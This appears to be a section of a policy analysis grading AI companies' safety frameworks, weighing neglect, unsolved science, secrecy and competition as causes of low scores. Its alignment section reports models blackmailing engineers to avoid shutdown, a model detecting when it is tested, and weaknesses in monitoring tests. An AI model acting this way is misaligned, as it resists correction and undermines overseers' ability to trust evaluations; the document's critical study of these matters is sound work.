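All four could be true at once, but they predict different patterns of low marks.

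| Explanation | Which marks should be low | For whom | What would raise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved science | Those that need a working method of control or a reliable estimate of risk | Every company, however willing | Research results |
| Neglect of feasible steps | Those that need only a decision, some staff or some money | Some companies and not others | Copying a rival, or pressure to do so |
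| Secrecy | Those that depend on public documents | Companies that disclose little | Publication, or access for outside reviewers |
| Competition | Those that would slow a company down or tie its hands | Companies close to the front of the race | Rules that bind all rivals at once |

### What companies could copy from one another

SaferAI's study offers a way to distinguish low scores caused by unsolved science from those caused by neglect. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria, then combined those scores using the usual weights. They call the result the peer ceiling. Suppose company A scores 80% for auditing and 0% for testing, while company B scores 0% for auditing and 60% for testing. If the two criteria count equally, A scores 40% overall and B scores 30%. The peer ceiling is 70%, because a company could adopt both A's audits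 and B's tests.

The peer ceiling, which is the score a company could reach by copying what its peers do best, is 54% in the latest version of the study (52% in an earlier version). The median score is 18%. The table splits the marks a median company loses into those it could gain by copying its peers and those no company has earned.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Peer ceiling | Marks available by copying | Marks nobody has earned |
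|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 | 46 |

In governance, a typical company loses more than twice as many marks for lacking practices its peers already follow as for lacking practices no company follows. In risk analysis, roughly the reverse is true. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has an adoption problem, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies can copy these. They have far fewer existing methods to copy for estimating the chance that a new kind of software escapes control.

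The details support the charge that companies have neglected governance, which they could improve without any new discovery about AI. G42 is the only one of the twelve companies whose framework sets up a dedicated management committee for risk, and Anthropic is the only one with a clear equivalent of an executive risk officer. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

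The same is true of some technical work. Anthropic got full marks for saying how often it would test its models, measured both in months and in computing power, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Amazon scored 74% for describing how it secures its models, while xAI and Naver scored zero. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had also kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

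Even companies near the bottom did some things well. Cohere came last overall but got the best score for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. xAI failed the FLI index, but Stelling and colleagues consider its risk model the leading example in any framework. The model is a five-step account of how AI could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon.

A company with no framework can also start from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains sample wording and sections for a developer to fill in, based mainly on the European code of practice. METR released it into the public domain, so anyone can copy it. It would be an easy starting point for Z.ai and Mistral, which both promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

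Companies with higher scores would gain less from copying the best practice in every area. Anthropic, at 34%, would gain 20 points, while Cohere, at 8%, would gain 46. Both would still be missing 46 points. Neglect therefore accounts for less than a third of Anthropic's lost marks and half of Cohere's. This is the pattern to expect if some companies have neglected feasible steps and all of them also face a harder problem.

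### Where the peer ceiling misleads

One company's high score on a criterion doesn't prove that the practice is easy. SaferAI scored promises, and on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company further from the frontier may find it easier to publish an ambitious commitment because it faces less pressure to carry it out. A practice that works at one company may also fail at another.

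Another reason the ceiling is probably a little too high is that scorers make mistakes in both directions, and the highest of twelve scores tends to be one that was too generous.

A developer can publish a safety framework long before fully implementing it. In answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said in 2026 that it was still implementing its Preparedness Framework, the current version of which dates from April 2025, while Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own framework. But SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 33% and an earlier version of Google DeepMind's only 20%, so Google DeepMind may have finished sooner partly because it had promised less.

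A low top score is even weaker evidence that companies can't do better. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, though a company could make that promise immediately in one sentence. Almost none described asking regulators or the public how much risk would be acceptable, which is part of the risk analysis score and requires no new mathematics.

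Companies used to do better on some criteria. OpenAI's first framework set up a team to look for categories of risk that nobody had listed yet. The current version doesn't, and no company now scores above 10% on looking for such risks. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration over the pace of 2020 to 2024, such as a doubling. It later replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". When a leading company drops its best practice, the highest score any company gets can fall, even though the practice is no harder than before.

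Nobody has earned some of the 61 missing marks in risk analysis because the whole industry has therefore neglected the work they require. Unsolved science is a more plausible explanation for the low scores on measures against loss of control. OpenAI has the best score for these, at 30%, and the median is 6%. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its future models are safe but didn't explain how it would do this, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches but didn't name them. Stelling and colleagues think this vagueness may reflect reasonable uncertainty about what works.

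### Whether alignment methods work yet

Researchers made real progress on alignment in 2026, mainly on failures that they already knew how to measure.

One of these came from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed AI models in fictional workplaces, and models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic trained older Claude models on similar stories to correct this behavior. The models misbehaved less on the original test, but separate automated audits found no improvement. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* points out that such training also makes the test less useful, because a good score no longer reveals much about the model.

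Other training worked better. When Anthropic trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the test was a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a related way to influence what a model learns. Between pretraining and the usual alignment training, they trained the model on artificial documents discussing how it is meant to behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour such as blackmail. So developers have some control over how what a model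 learns carries over to new situations, which is the part of the problem that Pachocki considers unsolved.

These results all concern misbehaviour that researchers know how to provoke and measure. Researchers have no comparable score for an aim that a model hides until it's confident nobody is testing it.

Even an excellent score can be misleading. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time when Anthropic tested it for misalignment, but that it had also become much better at detecting when it was being tested.

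Looking inside the model may help to catch this. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, tools that get models to report on their own internal workings have already proved useful in pre-release audits, where researchers use them to generate hypotheses and then check those hypotheses by other means.

Researchers disagree about whether more work will be enough. Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable, probably with help from more powerful AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody had shown that superintelligence can be controlled, and that evidence from several fields suggests it can't be, at least not fully. The 2026 results count against the most pessimistic view of alignment research, since some methods clearly do more than hide the symptom. But they don't settle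 the disagreement, because they all come from models that people can still test and correct.

Who is right in the long run matters less for the grades than the fact that developers can't yet rely on their training methods to carry over to new situations. That is enough to keep every company from an A or a B, but it doesn't explain why none has a C.

Some weaknesses in this area could be addressed without new science. In April 2026 Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* on its model Claude Mythos Preview, and corrected it three days later. One correction made clear that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Anthropic could have tested the whole system with existing methods, and layered safeguards need such a test because their weaknesses may overlap. Another correction limited some of the conclusions to failures like those found in this model, excluding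 "all future alignment risks", which are the risks the existential safety grade is about.

### Plans that outsiders cannot read

If secrecy explained the low scores, companies would be better prepared than they look. The Future of Life Institute asked companies directly whether they had a plan to keep human-level or more capable AI controllable, safe and beneficial.

| Company | Answer | What it offered in support |
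|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, publicly | Its page of safety principles, and research posts |
| Meta | Yes, publicly | Its safety framework |
| Anthropic | Yes, internally | A link to its Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Z.ai | Yes, internally | Nothing, because solutions are still uncertain |

The published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind, and the other four companies in the index didn't return it. Anthropic's answer is a little confusing because it chose "internally" but linked to a document that FLI's staff had already assessed. OpenAI and Meta also referred to documents FLI had considered. Z.ai was the only company that said it had a strategy but showed none of it.

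Z.ai may well have done more than it has published. It told FLI that it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, held a live emergency drill in the past year and kept a round-the-clock duty roster. FLI gave it some credit for these measures, but they are preparations for accidents with current products. Z.ai described its safety team as at least ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. It has published no research that FLI counts towards existential safety. A company without such research could still have a serious strategy for superhuman AI, but that would be surprising.

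Z.ai's reason for not publishing is also weak, because outsiders are more likely to find useful corrections when solutions are uncertain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published approaches they describe as unfinished, and critics have found real problems in both.

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a plan private. A detailed account of a company's security would help thieves. A description of how it catches deceptive models could end up in later models' training data and might teach them what to avoid. But these reasons apply only to particular details, and a company can still say who can halt a training run, what evidence would make them do it, and how much risk it accepts.

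Even if a secret plan is excellent, outsiders have no good reason to be reassured by it. A company's claim to have a good plan is almost no evidence that it does, because a company that sincerely believed in a bad plan might say the same. Outsiders also can't look for mistakes the company's staff have missed, and other developers can't copy the parts that work.

A company can also change a secret plan without outsiders noticing. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Because it publishes each version with a record of the changes, outsiders could see that it had dropped its promise to pause, and could object.

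Publication doesn't remove the need for trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was moderately reassured by how much alarming information Anthropic had chosen to disclose in August, but only on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst. Outside reviewers with private access, such as METR, can partly check that assumption while the company keeps sensitive details confidential. Z.ai could ask for such a review without publishing its strategy.

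Secrecy may explain part of Z.ai's F, and perhaps some of the grades of companies that didn't answer FLI. It's a poor explanation for the D+ grades of Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish more than any other developer and pointed to published documents when FLI asked for their plans.

### Competition and the timing of weaker promises

Competition should do the most damage to promises that would slow a company down, and this seems to have happened at Anthropic. The company's first policy contained procedural promises that were easy to keep, such as appointing an executive to oversee the policy, and a harder promise to pause. The executive's post has survived every rewrite so far, but the unconditional promise to pause has not.

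Anthropic itself blames competition. According to GovAI, its main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was a collective action problem that no company could solve by slowing down alone. The new policy is organised around this idea, opening with recommendations for the whole industry and placing Anthropic's commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were less explicit, but both now allow themselves to consider rivals' behaviour when deciding what is safe enough.

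Anthropic was apparently about to take the lead, or had already taken it, when it dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later it published its risk assessment of Mythos, which the Future of Life Institute called the strongest model then available. If rivals' progress had forced Anthropic to drop the promise, one would expect the company to have been falling behind.

This doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, since a leading company can still fear being overtaken. But the timing fits at least as well with the explanation that companies drop promises that are about to become hard to keep. xAI published its final framework a month after releasing Grok 4 and left out the draft's hacking thresholds, which Grok 4 had exceeded. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. In both cases,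 the most obvious change in the company's circumstances was its own new model.

These are only a few cases, and their dates don't show which account is right. Developers release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. A company may also have rushed its own model because of a rival, in which case both accounts are partly right.

Competition is a much less convincing explanation when companies weaken promises that take almost no effort to keep. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that would review its decisions, which didn't delay its models. In September 2025, the company replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's August 2025 framework dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, which takes some time, and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. Stelling and colleagues found no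 published explanation for either company's changes, whereas Anthropic defended its own at length.

Competition doesn't explain the distribution of grades especially well either. Anthropic and OpenAI compete most directly with each other, and they have the highest marks for existential safety. Mistral and Alibaba Cloud are further from the lead and have published no strategy. A first plan for superhuman AI would take a few people a few months and wouldn't require either company to delay a model, though both may feel they can't spare the effort while catching up.

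FLI notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Over roughly the same period, four of them weakened their promises to pause. The new laws require large developers to have a framework but leave the conditions for a pause largely to them. Competition predicts this result, because all of a company's main rivals also had to write frameworks, whereas a company that paused would have been acting alone. This suggests that a shared legal duty to halt would raise that part of the grade more than further criticism would.

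Competition could also help explain why nobody has published a limit on catastrophic risk. Suppose a company announced that it would accept a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of a model. Newspapers would report that it was willing to gamble with everyone's lives, while rivals that accepted ten times as much risk and said nothing would escape attention. Requiring every developer to publish a figure on the same day would remove most of this disadvantage. If companies still couldn't produce a defensible figure, that would show that the obstacle was the science rather than competition.

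### Whether an impossible test excuses anyone

Unsolved science explains why no company gets an A or a B, and much of the weakness on loss of control. Neglect explains most of the poor governance marks and why several companies have no strategy at all. Competition explains the retreat from promises to pause better than it explains anything else. A mixture of these probably explains why even the top companies don't get a C. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the staff to write down a basic strategy, but a useful one would include the conditions under which they would stop, and none of them wants to be the only one bound by such a commitment.

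A developer might object that it's unfair to fail anyone on a test that no one can pass. This is reasonable as a complaint about blame, because nobody should think less of Anthropic's researchers for not solving a problem that no one else has solved.

A failing grade for readiness can describe the danger accurately even if it is unfair to the people being graded, and that unfairness wouldn't justify the companies carrying on as if they had passed. Suppose no drug company knew how to find out whether a new medicine would kill patients ten years later. The chemists would have done nothing wrong, but a regulator would still refuse to approve the medicine until somebody found a way.

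Cohere's framework leaves out the risk that AI systems might act autonomously or copy themselves, on the grounds that studies of how likely this is are "limited in their methodological maturity". Immature research leaves the size of the risk uncertain, so it's a poor reason to treat the risk as small enough to leave out.

Companies can reply that if a careful developer withdraws, careless ones will do the work instead. This could justify staying in the race if the company's participation lowers the total risk. It wouldn't justify staying without a stated limit on risk or a rule for when to stop, because a company can set those without having solved alignment.

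Plans for what to do if alignment research fails matter more if alignment turns out to be very hard. A company with a proven method of control could manage with a sketchy plan, but developers that don't know whether their methods will work need one much more. They also have less excuse for not having one when they say the problem is hard.
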